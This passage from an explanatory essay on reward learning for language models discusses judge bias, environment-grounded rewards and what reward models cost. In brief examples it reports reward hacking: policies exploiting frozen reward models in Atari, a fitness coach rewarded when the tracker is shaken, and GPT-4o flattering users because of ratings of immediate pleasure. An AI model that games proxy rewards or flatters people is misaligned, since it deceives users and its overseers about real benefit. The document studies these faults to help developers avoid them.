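Consistent errors are more dangerous, because extra labels do not average them out. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judge's scores for synthetic chatbot conversations were too high by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error like this distorts a comparison only if it raises the scores of some answers, such as long ones, more than others. To find such a bias, the developer needs judgments from someone who does not share it. In the example, cutting the experts' share from a tenth to a hundredth would save about another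 $3.4 million but leave only 950 expert judgments to cover every kind of project and every round of training.

### Rewards from real consequences

In their 2025 essay Welcome to the Era of Experience, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a way to avoid most of these judgments. They argue that human judges usually rate an action before anyone has seen its consequences, as when an expert rates a cake recipe without baking the cake. A policy trained on such ratings cannot discover better strategies that the judge fails to appreciate.

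Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from their own experience over long periods, with rewards grounded in the environment. A language tutor's reward could come from the student's exam results, and a fitness coach's from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. People could still give feedback, but they would report what happened, such as whether a cake tasted good. Since the world produces these signals anyway, a small amount of human feedback could support a large amount of learning.

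The proposal still relies on learned rewards, because someone or something has to decide which signals matter for a user's goal and how to combine them. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward, which the developer adjusts according to how satisfied the user is. This network is a reward model whose advantage over an ordinary one is that it can take the consequences into account.

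One objection is that consequences can be slow to arrive, as with a business strategy, even when measuring them costs little. A simulation is faster, but someone has to build it accurately. One reader of willdepue's essay points out that nobody can simulate a domain they don't understand well enough to model, such as the inside of a cell. A researcher told Barber and Denain that even for ordinary software, many of the cloned websites on offer are too buggy to be useful.

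A measured consequence can also be a poor proxy for the goal. An AI fitness coach rewarded for recorded steps would earn reward even if its user just shook the tracker. The ratings that made GPT-4o flatter people were grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, because they came from users' reactions to its actual answers. But they reflected immediate pleasure instead of lasting benefit. Silver and Sutton expect developers to correct a bad reward gradually as users express dissatisfaction, but that works only for faults users can notice.

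Grounded rewards therefore work best where results come quickly and closely match the goal, as in running code or selling a product. Elsewhere, using them avoids paying for labels, but developers have to build environments, wait for results and audit the measurements.

### Conditions for staying competitive

For reward learning to remain a general-purpose method as tasks get longer, five conditions would have to hold. Earlier experiments and products provide some evidence on each:

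| Condition | Case that meets it | Case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Labels grow more slowly than task length | DeepSeekMath-V2: repeated grading replaced experts in the last two rounds | Open-ended projects lasting days: no experiment yet shows it |
| Scoring stays cheap beside generation | Rufus-Air: an 8-billion-parameter model scored a 106-billion-parameter policy | A leading model that rereads a long project for every criterion |
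| The judge improves with the policy | DeepSeekMath-V2: the grader and prover trained in turn | Atari: new policies exploited frozen reward models in three games |
| One reward serves many tasks | Yin and colleagues: one reward model improved conversation, mathematics and code | Rufus-Air: the reward model was unreliable on agent tasks |
| The reward works with another optimiser | Lanchantin and colleagues: one reward model worked with both GRPO and online DPO | Offline DPO: the policy's built-in reward judged new answers less accurately |

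The condition on labels is the hardest to meet. If judging a piece of work always takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, a developer who moves from 40-hour to 400-hour projects pays ten times as much per judgment. Buying fewer labels helps. In the example, starting with 5,000 judgments instead of 50,000 would save $18 million and, by Aouad and colleagues' formula with p at 0.01, give up only about 18% of the possible gain. But a developer can repeat such cuts only a limited number of times, while the cost of each judgment keeps rising with the length of the task. So critics and other helpers would have to reduce the fraction of the work an expert needs to examine, as repeated grading did for DeepSeek's proofs.

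Scoring short answers takes little compute. When Plesner and colleagues ran Gemma 4 26B on their own hardware, it graded an answer in about half a second on one H100 GPU. At that speed, grading all 5.3 million answers from R1-Zero's training would take about 750 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the GPU time the run itself took. R1-Zero's answers were often much longer than the medical answers Gemma graded, but even if grading took ten times as long, it would add less than 10% to the run's GPU time.

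On long projects, however, an expensive judge can cost more than generating the work it grades. Erdil and colleagues estimate that generating a half-million-token rollout costs $7.50. Having Claude Opus 4.6 read it once would add about $3.10, or 42%. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a separate call for each criterion, so that one judgment does not influence another, and the research benchmark they used has an average of 14 criteria per question. Fourteen readings would cost about $44, nearly six times as much as the rollout. Reusing the stored text between calls would reduce this considerably, and a cheap judge would cost only about 57 cents for all fourteen. Meeting the condition therefore depends on whether cheap judges can assess long work reliably, which neither study tested.

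Letting the policy act as its own judge, as DeepSeek-V4 does, is the simplest way to make the two improve together. But a self-grading run failed in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, so developers can't assume that the judge will improve as fast as the policy, and they still have to audit it.

The evidence that one reward can serve many tasks is stronger. Yin and colleagues compared their models with General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained on 230,000 questions with known answers, drawn from many fields. It was better at the hardest mathematics, but the additional checkable questions did not make up for the lack of a reward for conversation. It scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the two conversation tests, compared with 61.2 and 79.4 for the model trained on 5,000 chat requests with a reward model.

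The comparison understates the cost of reward learning, because Yin and colleagues downloaded a reward model whose developers had already paid for its labels. But any developer can save money the same way. The reward model's size was not a major expense either. Models with 3 and 4 billion parameters led to slightly higher scores on Arena-Hard than the 8-billion-parameter one, but lower scores on AlpacaEval 2.

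A reward that works with different optimisers would protect a developer's investment if something better replaced reinforcement learning. Leike and colleagues designed their approach with this in mind, and it has worked well so far. Developers use the same kind of reward model to choose the best of many answers, to build pairs for DPO and to train the specialists that teach a distilled model. But a new optimiser may exploit errors that the old one missed, so a developer who switches can keep the labels and the reward model but has to measure again how far it is safe to train.
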